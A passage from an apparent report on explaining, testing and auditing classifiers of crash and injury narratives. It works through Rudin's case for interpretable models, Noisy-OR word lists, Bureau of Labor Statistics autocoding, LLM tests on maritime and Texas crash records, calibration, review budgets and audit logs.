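The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She treats an explanation of an opaque model as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so if the opaque model is needed, its explanation must be wrong about it in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and a driver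 who receives one cannot tell whether her case is among them.

This argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which fit a simple formula to the classifier. It applies less to occlusion, because the drop in probability after deleting "earlier" is a fact about the classifier itself. Rudin objects that explanations of that kind leave too much out. She shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute. The maps look almost identical, so knowing which part of the image mattered doesn't reveal what the network did with it.

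An imitation can also produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and said COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through factors correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model might predict an encoder's labels from the word "interstate" when the encoder relied on descriptions of queues, which are common on interstates.

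People often have to combine a model's output with information the model lacks. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, an analyst who finds an earlier crash in a dispatch log can't tell how much an opaque classifier's output already accounts for such a crash.

Rudin considers two possible laws for high-stakes decisions. One would ban opaque models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The European and US rules described above contain neither requirement. Even the ban would let Kentucky use an encoder to find secondary crashes, since logistic regression made more mistakes on that task.

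Rudin doubts that such gaps are common, but she makes that claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A word in a narrative is a poorer feature, because its meaning depends on the words around it. Her best evidence involving text comes from a project that used free-text repair tickets, among other data, to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models then helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching methods would have.

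### Keyword rules and rule lists

The keyword rule described earlier resembles a real one that Zhang and Chen cite. The Kentucky researchers used a keyword filter themselves when they built their dataset. Before reviewing narratives by hand, they discarded any without an indicator such as "crash", "wreck" or one of several police radio codes, which removed about half of the candidate pairs of crashes. A reader can easily see that such a filter could miss a narrative like "traffic stopped for an overturned truck".

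Software can also choose the rules. Rudin's example is CORELS, which searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of records misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from one Florida county, CORELS produced three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

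For narratives, the conditions could be phrases such as "previous crash". The penalty would have to be set carefully for rare categories. Only 2.1% of the Arkansas fatal crashes involved a work zone, so a rule that found a third of those with no false alarms would cut the error rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the software would reject it with λ at 0.01.

### A logistic regression worked by hand

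The logistic regression described earlier used plain word counts. The Kentucky researchers weighted the counts so that rare words mattered more than common ones, a method called TF-IDF. A simple version multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the narrative by a rarity factor:

rarity = log₁₀(number of narratives ÷ number containing the word)

The table applies this to the narrative about Unit 1 and Unit 2, using invented figures for a collection of 10,000 narratives. All other words have a weight of zero.

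| Word | Times used | Narratives containing it | Rarity | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | 1 | 100 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| interstate | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| traffic | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| stopped | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| collision | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| behind | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| unit | 3 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.8. With a starting value of −2.8, the total is 1.0, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier labels the crash as secondary.

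An auditor can repeat this sum with a calculator. If the result doesn't match the stored probability, the agency has probably kept the wrong version of the model. The auditor can also work out what would change the label. Replacing "an earlier collision" with "a red light" would lower the total by 1.7 and the probability to 0.33, which is the right result. But removing "interstate" would lower the total to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the model would not classify the same collision on a city street as secondary.

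The definition of a secondary crash doesn't mention the type of road, so the weight of 1.2 needs investigating. It might reflect a real difference in how often secondary crashes happen on interstates, or only the way the agency chose its training records. An auditor can't determine which explanation is correct from the weight alone.

She can also search for words that should matter but don't. If "wreck" has a weight of zero, the most important word in "backed up from a wreck" adds nothing to the phrase's score. Other faults can't be fixed by editing the list. Zhang and Chen note that models of this kind handle negation and causation poorly. Here "no" has a weight of zero, so "no earlier collision" scores the same as "an earlier collision".

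*Identifying secondary crashes using text mining techniques* (2020) found that single words worked better than more complicated schemes, such as adding word pairs.

Additive models are a more flexible relative of logistic regression. They replace each weight with a curve:

total = starting value + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve f shows how one feature changes the total, and people can inspect it on a graph. If x₁ is the number of words between "earlier" and "collision", for example, its curve might be high for a gap of up to three words and then drop to zero. A single weight cannot express that pattern. Rudin reports that an additive model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for an opaque model with explanations.

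### Noisy-OR in a highway agency's tool

Qin, Kate and colleagues (2022), in *Development of the Crash Information Extraction, Analysis and Classification Tool (CIEACT)*, describe a readable classifier that they built into a web tool for Wisconsin's transportation department. It gives every word and every pair of consecutive words a probability based on simple counts:

p(w) = (uses in positive narratives + 1) / (uses in all narratives + 2)

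Positive narratives are those that officers marked as belonging to the category. The added 1 and 2 stop a rare word from scoring a perfect 1. The tool then combines the probabilities with a formula called Noisy-OR:

score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

In a Noisy-OR classifier, one strong word is enough for a high score, and each further word can only raise it. Unlike logistic regression, Noisy-OR cannot count a word as evidence against the category.

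In one of the Wisconsin narratives, a driver on Interstate 41 hit a metal beam left in the road "from a previous crash". The published probabilities are 0.88 for "previous", 0.98 for "a previous" and 0.97 for "previous crash". The formula combines them as 1 − 0.12 × 0.02 × 0.03, which is more than 0.999. It treats the three as separate pieces of evidence, although they come from a single phrase.

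The published list also shows a serious fault. It gives "i41" a probability of 0.87 and "on i41" 0.91, which combine to 1 − 0.13 × 0.09 = 0.988. Qin and colleagues set the threshold for a secondary crash at 0.95, so the tool would flag any narrative containing "on i41", even if there had been no earlier crash. It flagged 4,855 of 40,516 test narratives, but officers had marked only 287 of those as secondary. Officers miss many secondary crashes, but highway names probably account for some of the extra flags. Qin and colleagues warn that common words unrelated to secondary crashes may cause false alarms.

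The method began as a way to find work-zone crashes that officers had failed to mark. In *Identification and analysis of misclassified work-zone crashes using text mining techniques*, Sayed, Qin and colleagues (2021) found that the top ten words included "flagman" and "roadworks" but also "kampo", which scored 0.917 and carried no useful meaning. The formula gives that score to a word that occurs ten times in work-zone narratives and never elsewhere. "Zoo" scored 0.56 because of long-running construction at Milwaukee's Zoo Interchange. The word was reasonable evidence of a work zone while construction lasted, but it would cause classification errors afterward.

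Users of the tool can download the word list and see the influential words highlighted in each narrative. The National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Reporting of Impaired and Distracted Driving* (2026) shows sample results from a work-zone model in which "construction" has a probability of about 0.56 and "a construction" 0.60. A narrative about a driver who struck "a construction cone" scored 0.823, as the formula predicts. Another narrative contains "construction" twice. According to Qin and colleagues, repeated words count each time, which would give about 0.80, but the tool gave 0.557, so it seems to count each word only once. A reader can find this mismatch with a calculator and a published screenshot, which would be impossible with an encoder.

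### Named questions and stored examples

Newer designs use a language model to read the narrative but make the last step of the decision visible. A concept-bottleneck model answers a set of named questions and then combines the answers by a readable rule. In this invented example, an encoder answers three questions about the running narrative with probabilities, and a logistic regression combines them:

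| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the narrative mention an earlier crash? | 0.96 | 3 | 2.88 |
| Did this crash happen at its scene or in its queue? | 0.90 | 3 | 2.70 |
| Were both impacts part of one crash? | 0.05 | −3 | −0.15 |

With a starting value of −4, the total is 1.43 and the probability 0.81. The questions follow the official definition, and the third deals with officers' most common misunderstanding. If a reviewer decided that both impacts were part of one crash, she could change 0.05 to 1, and the probability would fall to 0.19. The agency could also measure the encoder's accuracy on each question by having people answer the same questions from the narrative.

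People still can't see how the encoder gets from the text to 0.96. Its answers may also carry hidden information. If the agency trains the encoder and the final rule together, training may lead the encoder to raise its second answer slightly whenever "interstate" appears, because doing so improves the final labels. Rounding the answers to yes or no before combining them would remove most of this hidden information, but it would also discard real uncertainty.

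*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes models that deliberately weaken the bottleneck with a "side-channel", a direct route from the input to the label that bypasses the questions. This improves performance, but researchers have yet to study its effect on interpretability. It makes the models unsuitable for an agency that has to explain individual labels, because the answers to the questions no longer fully account for the result.

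Prototype models classify a new case by comparing it with stored examples. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by matching parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, to parts of training photographs. It computes the label from a weighted sum of the similarities. She stresses that the model actually uses these comparisons to produce the label, rather than having them added afterward as an explanation.

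A similar layer could be added to an encoder. It might label the running example "secondary" because the encoder gives it numbers close to those of two stored narratives about rear-end crashes in queues. An analyst could read both and judge whether the comparison was sensible. But Rudin's complaint about heat maps applies here too, because the analyst would see which narratives matched without learning why. The match might be due only to all three mentioning an interstate. Showing a driver the matching narratives could also disclose other people's crashes.

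### Logistic regression on a language model's numbers

Not every logistic regression is readable. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, sorted 42,000 descriptions of medical devices into three risk classes and credited logistic regression with "clear interpretability". They describe training it on the 768 numbers that a version of BERT produced for each description, rather than on word counts, but elsewhere they list its input as either weighted word counts or BERT's numbers.

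With BERT's numbers as input, the formula is

total = starting value + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

Each h is one of BERT's unnamed numbers, so the weights w are as hard to interpret as those in the last step of a fine-tuned encoder. An auditor can't tell from a weight of 0.8 on h₃₁₂ which words or facts matter.

Han and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing XGBoost, that BERT's numbers may not correspond to individual words. The same is true for logistic regression. The words they report for it, such as "box" for high-risk devices, come from Anchors, the if-then explanation method that Ribeiro and colleagues designed for opaque models. An agency that wants a readable regression therefore has to check what the regression's inputs are.

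### Is a list of thousands of weights readable?

A typical word list is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Sayed and colleagues, for example, started with 10,875 words and 96,550 word pairs. *LinguaSynth* (2025) calls its logistic regression for news articles "fully interpretable", although one group of features alone contains about 1,500 pairs of grammatical categories. Rudin's standard is much stricter, since she cites the same seven-item limit as Wachter and colleagues.

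*No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even models described this way need explaining. Rudin agrees that no single definition is possible, but she thinks each field can set its own. For safety records, it helps to distinguish understanding one label from understanding the whole classifier. A 35-word narrative contains at most 35 different words and 34 pairs of adjacent words, so at most 69 entries can affect its label, and usually only a few of them matter much. An analyst can follow a sum of so few entries even if the full list has 100,000.

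Understanding the whole classifier is harder. An auditor can sort the list of weights and search it for highway names or surnames, but she can't predict how thousands of weights will combine. Training also splits the effect of words that often occur together across their weights, so each of those weights is misleading when read alone.

A shorter list makes this easier. Rudin recommends scoring systems, which limit the weights to whole numbers, for example from −10 to 10, and penalize every nonzero weight. A secondary-crash score might give three points for "previous crash" and one for "debris". An officer could add up the score in her head, but a short list would miss more of the ways people describe a crash.

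### Writing to the rule

Readable rules may also be easier to exploit. If an emergency service published a rule that put texts containing "not breathing" at the top of the queue, someone with a sprained ankle could use those words to get help sooner.

Rudin answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed. With a good credit score, for instance, people raise their score by becoming more creditworthy. This argument is weaker for text, because someone can write "not breathing" without any change in the patient's condition. It is stronger for police officers, who usually gain nothing from a particular label. If they learned that the classifier looks for "work zone" and used the phrase whenever it was true, the records would improve. Sayed and colleagues urge officers to document work zones properly in the narrative for a similar reason.

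Opacity gives limited protection against gaming, since people who can see the results may discover by trial and error which phrases produce the label they want. An agency can also keep a readable rule confidential and show it only to auditors and courts. Auditors and courts could then check the whole rule, but the people whose records it labels still could not read it.

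## Testing the classifier and reviewing its output

An agency can account for an opaque classifier's labels without understanding the model's internal calculations. It can measure how often the labels are right, record how it produced each one, and have a person recheck any label that looks doubtful or that someone disputes.

### The case for proof over explanation

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an influential version of this argument, holds that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an agency to account. Few people can tell from code how a program will behave, and the code alone doesn't prove that the agency ran it. The paper puts more weight on procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed its rule before it saw the cases, applied the same rule to everyone and can prove it.

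One of their examples is the US visa lottery, in which a losing applicant cannot tell whether the draw was fair. Before the draw, the government could publish a cryptographic commitment to its program, which would reveal nothing about the program but prevent anyone from changing it later. Afterwards, the government could prove to each applicant that this program had produced her result. A road agency could do the same with an encoder, and a driver would know that nobody had treated her record differently. She still wouldn't know how well the encoder recognised secondary crashes, so the agency would also have to test it.

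In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see into government, from "reasoned transparency", which requires officials to justify what they do. They argue that an agency can give adequate reasons for using a machine-learning model without explaining its inner workings, by stating what the model is meant to predict, what data went into it and how well it performed in tests.

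An average error rate may not satisfy a driver whose own label is wrong, because it doesn't tell her whether hers is among the errors. Defenders of testing can rightly answer that, as with DataQs, she can have the label corrected without an explanation if she knows about it and objects. But that doesn't help other drivers with the same error who never find out about it.

Tests can also miss a fault completely, as they did with the classifier of internet posts that relied on the word "Posting". Testing it on posts from another collection would probably have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to think of that. The argument for testing therefore depends on how good the tests are, and two US statistical agencies have tested their classifiers very differently.

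### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks injury codes

People coded every case in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* until 2014, according to the survey's methods handbook. Oh reports that the Bureau first used software only to review human codes, then used it for more of the coding over several years.

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the Bureau compared a neural network with its manual coding. The Bureau took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the existing codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it independently. Experts in the national office then settled any disagreements. The network, an earlier design than the Bureau's current encoder, matched the final code for 78.6% of occupations and 69.8% of injury events. The original manual codes matched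 for 68.3% and 52.4%, even though they had been through automatic checks and both state and national review. Across all the codes, the network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

The comparison with human coders helps in judging whether an error rate of 30% for injury events is acceptable, since the manual process got nearly half of them wrong. It also affects which cases the Bureau should send to a human coder. Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that the Bureau tries every probability threshold from 0 to 100%. At each one, it takes the computer's code if the probability is above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then compares the combined codes with the experts' answers. It looks for the threshold that gives the best overall quality.

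That threshold may be lower than one would expect. Suppose the computer gives its code for an unclear fall a 0.60 probability of being correct. If human coders get such cases right only half the time, sending this one to them would make the statistics worse.

The Bureau also holds back a sample of cases and keeps reassessing the software on them. Without this sample, it would be relying on a test from 2011, even though job titles, equipment and ways of describing injuries change.

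The share of codes that the software assigns does not measure its accuracy. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey years, that share at the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell from 95% to 72% for the nature of the injury and rose from 83% to 89% for occupation. The Bureau does not give a reason in its table. In 2017, Measure had warned that a switch to new code lists could leave the software short of training examples and force a return to manual coding, so a change in the injury codes is one possible explanation for the fall. If the software had become less certain, having people assign more of the codes would have been the right response.

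The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the injury coder as in use and not high-impact, and says it lets staff concentrate on "complex or uncertain cases". In October 2024, Oh listed measuring any bias inherited from the underlying language model as future work. A random test of 1,000 cases might not reveal such bias. If the sample contained only a few narratives in imperfect English, for example, the encoder could do badly on them and still do well overall.

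### A weaker test on maritime near misses

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) describes a test of LLMs on the shipping companies' near-miss reports. Maritime experts labelled 200 randomly chosen records by selecting values from fixed menus. The Bureau then tried several prompts on two Meta models, Llama 3.2 and Maverick, which has over 100 times as many parameters. It ran both in its own protected computing environment.

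The main measure, "at least one match", was the share of records for which the model gave at least one cause the expert had also chosen.

| Model and prompt | Task | At least one match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, list of causes only | Causes | 46–53% |
| Llama 3.2, with descriptions and worked examples | Grouped causes | 56–63% |
| Maverick, with a description of the task | Grouped causes | 69–79% |
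| Maverick, with worked examples, titles and short summaries | Grouped causes, selected high-potential near misses | 83–94% |

The improvement is less impressive because the task also became easier. The Bureau reduced 23 causes to 11 groups, and the last row covers only selected near misses that could have had serious consequences. A better model and better prompts surely helped, but the figures don't show how much.

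"At least one match" is also a very lenient measure. For the near miss in which someone bumped the switch for a ship's watertight doors, the LLM listed five causes. If an expert had chosen only "Poor/Bad Design", the record would count as a success even if the other four were wrong. A program that picked five causes at random would match a single expert choice 22% of the time with 23 causes to choose from, and 45% with 11 groups. The Bureau defines two stricter measures, one of which requires exactly the expert's set of causes, but the table doesn't use them. The table's figures therefore give little support to the claim of "high accuracy" in the Bureau's summary.

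Grouping also discards information by merging "Carelessness", "Complacency/Laziness", "Distraction" and "Fatigue" into "Mental Lapse". The merged category is enough for a rough count, but a shipping company would change its rosters to address fatigue and would respond quite differently to carelessness. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics calls its results exploratory.

### The Texas study

Rafe and Das ran a much more thorough test of Jev, the model that returns probabilities without writing any text. They first screened 499,500 Texas crash narratives with ten yes-or-no questions, then coded 195,857 narratives with 27 questions. Sixteen of the 27 asked whether something was present, such as alcohol or a vehicle defect, and the rest asked for details, such as the type of medical episode. They chose 150,000 of the coded narratives at random and selected the others to include more of the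 rare events.

Small changes to a question's wording could fix specific errors. The question about aggressive driving had wrongly flagged police pursuits, so Rafe and Das added an exclusion for them and reran 2,000 narratives. Among the 13 that mentioned a pursuit, the number flagged fell from four to one, and the answers to the other questions barely changed. Rafe and Das found and fixed this fault without knowing anything about Jev's internal calculations.

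Three people with graduate training in transport safety then labelled 400 narratives. They used the definitions given to Jev but did not see its answers, the officer's coded fields or each other's labels. They were told to label what the narrative stated, not what had probably happened. They answered several questions about each narrative, and removing 49 unclear or disputed answers left 2,416 agreed labels. Rafe and Das had deliberately included many narratives for which Jev's answers were uncertain, so they weighted the results to represent the random sample.

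They also gave the same narratives to two LLMs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each to state a probability.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.0231 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.0282 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.885 | 0.0027 |

Claude was clearly more accurate than Jev, but the difference between Jev and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. The LLMs had some advantages, since they could reason before answering and received 20 narratives at a time. Coding the whole Texas archive would cost roughly $774 with Jev and $39,875 with a mid-priced LLM.

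Jev's F1 score varied widely between questions. It was 0.99 for animals on the road and 0.97 for driver fatigue, but only 0.69 for vehicle defects, 0.52 for wrong-way driving, 0.49 for intentional acts and 0.45 for unbelted occupants. Most of the labels Jev assigned in the last three categories were wrong, so an agency that published only the overall score would mislead anyone whose record carried one. The narratives contained the necessary information in most of these cases, because at least one of the LLMs scored above 0.85 on every weak question except wrong-way driving.

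Test results also depend on the reference used. Jev would have looked much worse if Rafe and Das had judged it against officers' coded fields instead of human labels. For drug involvement, Cohen's kappa was 0.48 against the coded fields and 0.96 against the human labels. Officers often mention something in the narrative but leave the corresponding field blank, so a correct flag looks like a false alarm.

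### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the narratives it gives a probability of 0.80 should be true cases. The F1 score doesn't measure calibration. A classifier that gave every true case 0.60 and every other narrative 0.40 would have a perfect F1 score at a threshold of 0.5, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

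Suppose a classifier gives 900 narratives a probability of 0.04 and 100 narratives a probability of 0.80. People read all of them and find 18 true cases in the first group, or 2%, and 90 in the second, or 90%. The calibration error is the average gap between the probability and the true rate, weighted by the number of records:

0.9 × |0.04 − 0.02| + 0.1 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.028

An agency that estimated the number of true cases by adding up the probabilities would get 900 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.80 = 116, when the correct number is 108.

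Jev's probabilities were wrong in a similar way. They averaged 4.8% across the 16 yes-or-no questions, but the true rate was 2.7%, so adding them up would overstate the total by about 80%. Its high probabilities were also too low, and its low ones too high. Claude overstated the totals too. GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the smallest calibration error, although Rafe and Das are inconsistent about whether it passed their formal test. The model with the most accurate answers had the least accurate probabilities, so an agency has to test answers and probabilities separately.

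Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing the model. In the invented example, the agency would replace 0.04 with 0.02 and 0.80 with 0.90. For a model that returns many different values, Rafe and Das fit a formula to the human labels:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))))

Here p is the original probability, and a and b are fitted numbers. Perfectly calibrated probabilities would give a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves p unchanged. For Jev, a was −0.82 and b was 1.63, which changes 0.05 to 0.004, 0.50 to 0.31 and 0.90 to 0.94. Recalibration keeps the records in the same order, so it doesn't improve how well Jev separates true cases from false ones.

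Rafe and Das fitted the formula on half of the narratives and tested it on the other half. The calibration error fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, a factor of 3.3. Each of the three coders spent only about 3.4 hours on the labels, which is little work for usable totals. Another state would have to repeat the work, because its officers write differently and its crashes have different causes.

A separate formula for each question is better, but Rafe and Das required at least 20 true cases to fit one. Only 11 of the 16 questions had enough. Calibration improved for 10 of these and got slightly worse for the other, vehicle defects.

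### Rare events and two-decimal probabilities

Jev returns probabilities only in steps of 0.01, which its developer had not documented, and it never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. Adding up its probabilities therefore overestimates the number of narratives containing an event that occurs in fewer than one in 100. If an event occurs in 100 of 100,000 narratives and every narrative gets at least 0.01, the probabilities add up to at least 1,000, ten times the true number.

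Rafe and Das prove that when a model never returns zero, its calibration error must be at least

smallest possible probability − true rate

The lowest probability Jev returned was 0.01, but officers' coded fields put phone use at 0.43% of crashes. If that were the true rate, Jev's calibration error would be at least 0.0057, however well it ranked the narratives. To be calibrated, it would have to return zero for at least 57% of them. In the most extreme case, pregnancy, Jev flagged 0.12% of narratives, but its average probability was 1.18%, and four-fifths of that average came from narratives with the minimum value of 0.01.

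Recalibration can produce smaller probabilities. The formula fitted across all the questions turns 0.01 into about 0.0002. But every narrative that started at 0.01 gets the same new value, so an analyst still can't tell which of them are slightly more likely to be positives. For very rare events, there may also be too few positive labels to fit the formula. The Texas reference set, for example, contained only four for pregnancy. Rafe and Das recommend estimating how often such events occur by counting flags or keyword matches instead of adding up probabilities.

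### Working out a review budget

Calibrated probabilities let an agency calculate how many flagged records people must read to reach a target precision. An accuracy target across all records would be useless for this, because when the event is rare, a program can meet the target without flagging anything.

Suppose an agency wants 95% precision from a classifier that flags 1,000 narratives, 600 with a probability of 0.95 and 400 with a probability of 0.60. If the classifier is calibrated, 570 flags in the first group and 240 in the second are correct, for a total of 810 and a precision of 81%.

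Its staff start with the 400 doubtful flags and remove any that are false. On average, they remove 40 for every 100 they read, so after r readings the precision is

810 / (1,000 − 0.4 × r)

This reaches 95% at 369 readings. The agency can leave the other 631 flags unread.

The calculation fails if the probabilities are wrong. If only 40% of the doubtful flags are right, the classifier starts with 730 correct flags, and 369 readings give

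730 / (1,000 − 0.6 × 369) = 93.8%

The staff would need to read 386 to reach the target. They could notice the problem themselves, because they would be removing 60 of every 100 flags instead of the 40 they expected. The calculation also assumes that readers never make mistakes.

Rafe and Das use a stricter definition, in which the flags that nobody reads must reach the target precision on their own. In the example, the agency could accept the 600 flags at 0.95 without reading them but would have to read the other 400. It would read 31 more flags, but the result would no longer depend on whether 0.60 was the right probability for the doubtful group.

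### Review budgets in Texas

The table gives the budgets for a target precision of 90%. Rafe and Das calculated them twice, first treating officers' coded fields as the truth and then using the human labels.

| Subject of the flag | Flags a year | Share to read, by coded fields | Share to read, by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on the road | 11,200 | 7% | 0% |
| Hydroplaning | 13,100 | 100% | 0% |
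| Drugs | 3,100 | 100% | 0% |
| Fatigue | 7,800 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Phone use | 5,800 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Alcohol | 20,300 | 100% | 5% |
| Medical episode | 5,900 | 100% | 14% |
| Unbelted occupant | 3,300 | 100% | 64% |
| Wrong-way driving | 8,000 | 100% | 72% |

People would have to check about 68,000 flags a year according to a test of Jev against the database's coded fields, but only about 9,800 according to a test against human labels. Most of the 9,800 are for wrong-way driving and seat belts. An agency that ran only the first test would therefore plan for about seven times as much reading as it needed.

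To avoid overly favorable results, Rafe and Das chose each acceptance threshold on half of the narratives and measured the budget on the other half. The smaller figures are still uncertain because the reference set contained only five true cases of an unbelted occupant, and Rafe and Das excluded the answers on which the coders disagreed. The budget for all 16 questions combined was 0.8% of flags, but it would be 6.9% if Jev had been wrong on every excluded answer.

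A classifier whose flags need little review can still miss many true cases. Jev's vehicle-defect flags needed no review because 96% were right, but Jev missed 46% of the narratives that described a defect. To find such misses, an agency also needs to read a random sample of unflagged records, as the Texas coders did.

The extra information from the narratives can change an agency's priorities. Officers' coded fields attribute 732 injury and fatal crashes a year to phone use. After recalibration, the narratives add an estimated 1,334. Coders confirmed 90% of the phone-use flags that the coded fields lacked, so the increase is credible. For seat belts they confirmed only 15%, so most of the 1,049 crashes that the narratives appear to add are probably Jev's mistakes.

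### What an audit log must hold

Test results describe a classifier in general. To answer questions about one label, an agency also needs a record of how the classifier produced that label. This table shows what a log might contain for the narrative about Unit 1 and Unit 2.

| Entry | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Text | The exact narrative sent to the model, after any removal of names, and anything else sent with it |
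| Model version | The full version identifier, or a saved copy of the model |
| Prompt | All the instructions, including the definition of a secondary crash |
| Settings | Any setting for randomness, the recalibration formula and the threshold for a "yes" |
| Output | The original answer and probability, before any processing |
| Reviewer's action | Who checked the label and when, what they looked at, what they changed and why |

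Each log entry prevents a different problem. If an officer later amends the narrative, running the classifier on the new text won't reproduce the old label. If the request contained 20 narratives, as in the Texas test of the LLMs, the other 19 might have influenced the answer, so the log should include them too. If the log records only a final "yes", nobody can tell whether the model's score was 0.51 or 0.99.

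Category definitions also change. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics revised its list of categories during the maritime project, and many records were reclassified from "Inspection" to "Rounds". Without the old list, an auditor might mistake this change for a model error. The Bureau keeps the companies' files in their original format and numbers each version of its dataset, which makes such changes easier to trace.

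The original output is worth keeping even when software overrides it. Jev answered all 27 questions at once, so it sometimes named a type of medical episode while giving a low probability that there had been one. Rafe and Das suppressed these contradictory details but stored them beside the final answers, so they could report that such contradictions occurred in up to 4% of the cases where they were possible, depending on the question.

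An agency that runs its own encoder can reproduce a label exactly from the log. It can also store a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Publishing the hash before using the model would be a simple version of the sealed envelope that Kroll and colleagues propose. An outside auditor could later use the hash to check that the saved model was the original, then run it on the logged text.

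A commercial model may become unavailable, leaving only the log. Rafe and Das recorded the version identifier that TypeSafe's service returned with every answer, which would reveal a change of model but not prevent one. If the company withdrew that version, nobody could repeat the study. The agency could still use the log to show a driver the text, instructions and probability behind her label, and a person could still compare the label with the narrative.

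The log also creates a privacy risk, because it is a second copy of sensitive text. The owner of the Texas data had already removed names and telephone numbers, but 0.29% of the narratives still contained a marker for a date of birth and 0.20% a driving-licence or other identification number. That is thousands of people in an archive of five million narratives. An agency should remove such details before sending the text to a vendor, and log the version it sent.

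## Do the explanations match what the model computed?

Test results can show how often a classifier is right, and logs can show how an agency produced a label, but neither can show which words the label depended on. An explanation is meant to identify those words, so its value depends on whether it is faithful to what the model computed. Because nobody can read the true reason from an encoder's parameters, researchers test explanations by changing the text or the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In these experiments, word scores and stated reasons usually carry some information about the model, but they are wrong often enough that an agency should test an explanation before relying on it.

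### Removing words and keeping words

Researchers usually check word scores with two tests. Comprehensiveness measures how much the label's probability changes when the software removes the highest-scored words, and a large change suggests those words mattered. Sufficiency measures how much it changes when the software keeps only those words, and a small change suggests they were enough to produce the label.

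The table shows both tests on the running example, in which the encoder gives the full narrative a 0.90 probability of describing a secondary crash and labels a crash "secondary" when the probability is above 0.5. The table treats only the three phrases as relevant and leaves the rest of the narrative in place, whereas a full sufficiency test would remove the rest too.

| Words the explanation picks | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
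|---|---|---|
| "earlier", "collision" | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "stopped traffic", "collision" | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "stopped traffic", "earlier" | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Removing any of the pairs changes the label, so their comprehensiveness scores are nearly the same. "Stopped traffic" and "collision" even score slightly higher than "earlier" and "collision", although this classifier depends mainly on the second pair occurring together. Sufficiency scores identify the right pair, because only "earlier" and "collision" keep the probability above 0.5 when the other words are removed.

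El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, 2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT, an encoder for legal text, to predict which of ten human-rights articles a state had allegedly violated, and ran both tests on it. They computed SHAP values for 200 court judgments, kept the highest-scored word pieces and replaced the rest with a mask marker. The predicted probability changed by an average of 0.129 with 1% of the pieces left, about five in a long judgment, and by 0.128 with 10% left.

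If the scores had ranked the evidence well, keeping ten times as many words should have brought the probability closer to its original value. It didn't, and one likely reason is that only about one of the ten articles applied to the average judgment. The model's original answer was therefore usually "no", and it probably also answers "no" for most articles when the document is nearly blank, whichever words the software keeps.

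Safety records would have the same problem because most categories are rare. If a classifier labels a nearly blank narrative "no", almost any explanation of a "no" would look sufficient. An agency should therefore report results for "yes" labels separately.

The experiment also shows that explanations can get worse while accuracy stays the same. El Kacemi and colleagues added a training penalty that was meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty hardly changed LegalBERT's accuracy or fairness, but with 10% of the pieces left, the probability moved by 0.180 instead of 0.128. The test result worsened in all five training runs. An agency that retrains its encoder should test the explanations again, even if the error rate hasn't changed.

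### The problem of unnatural text

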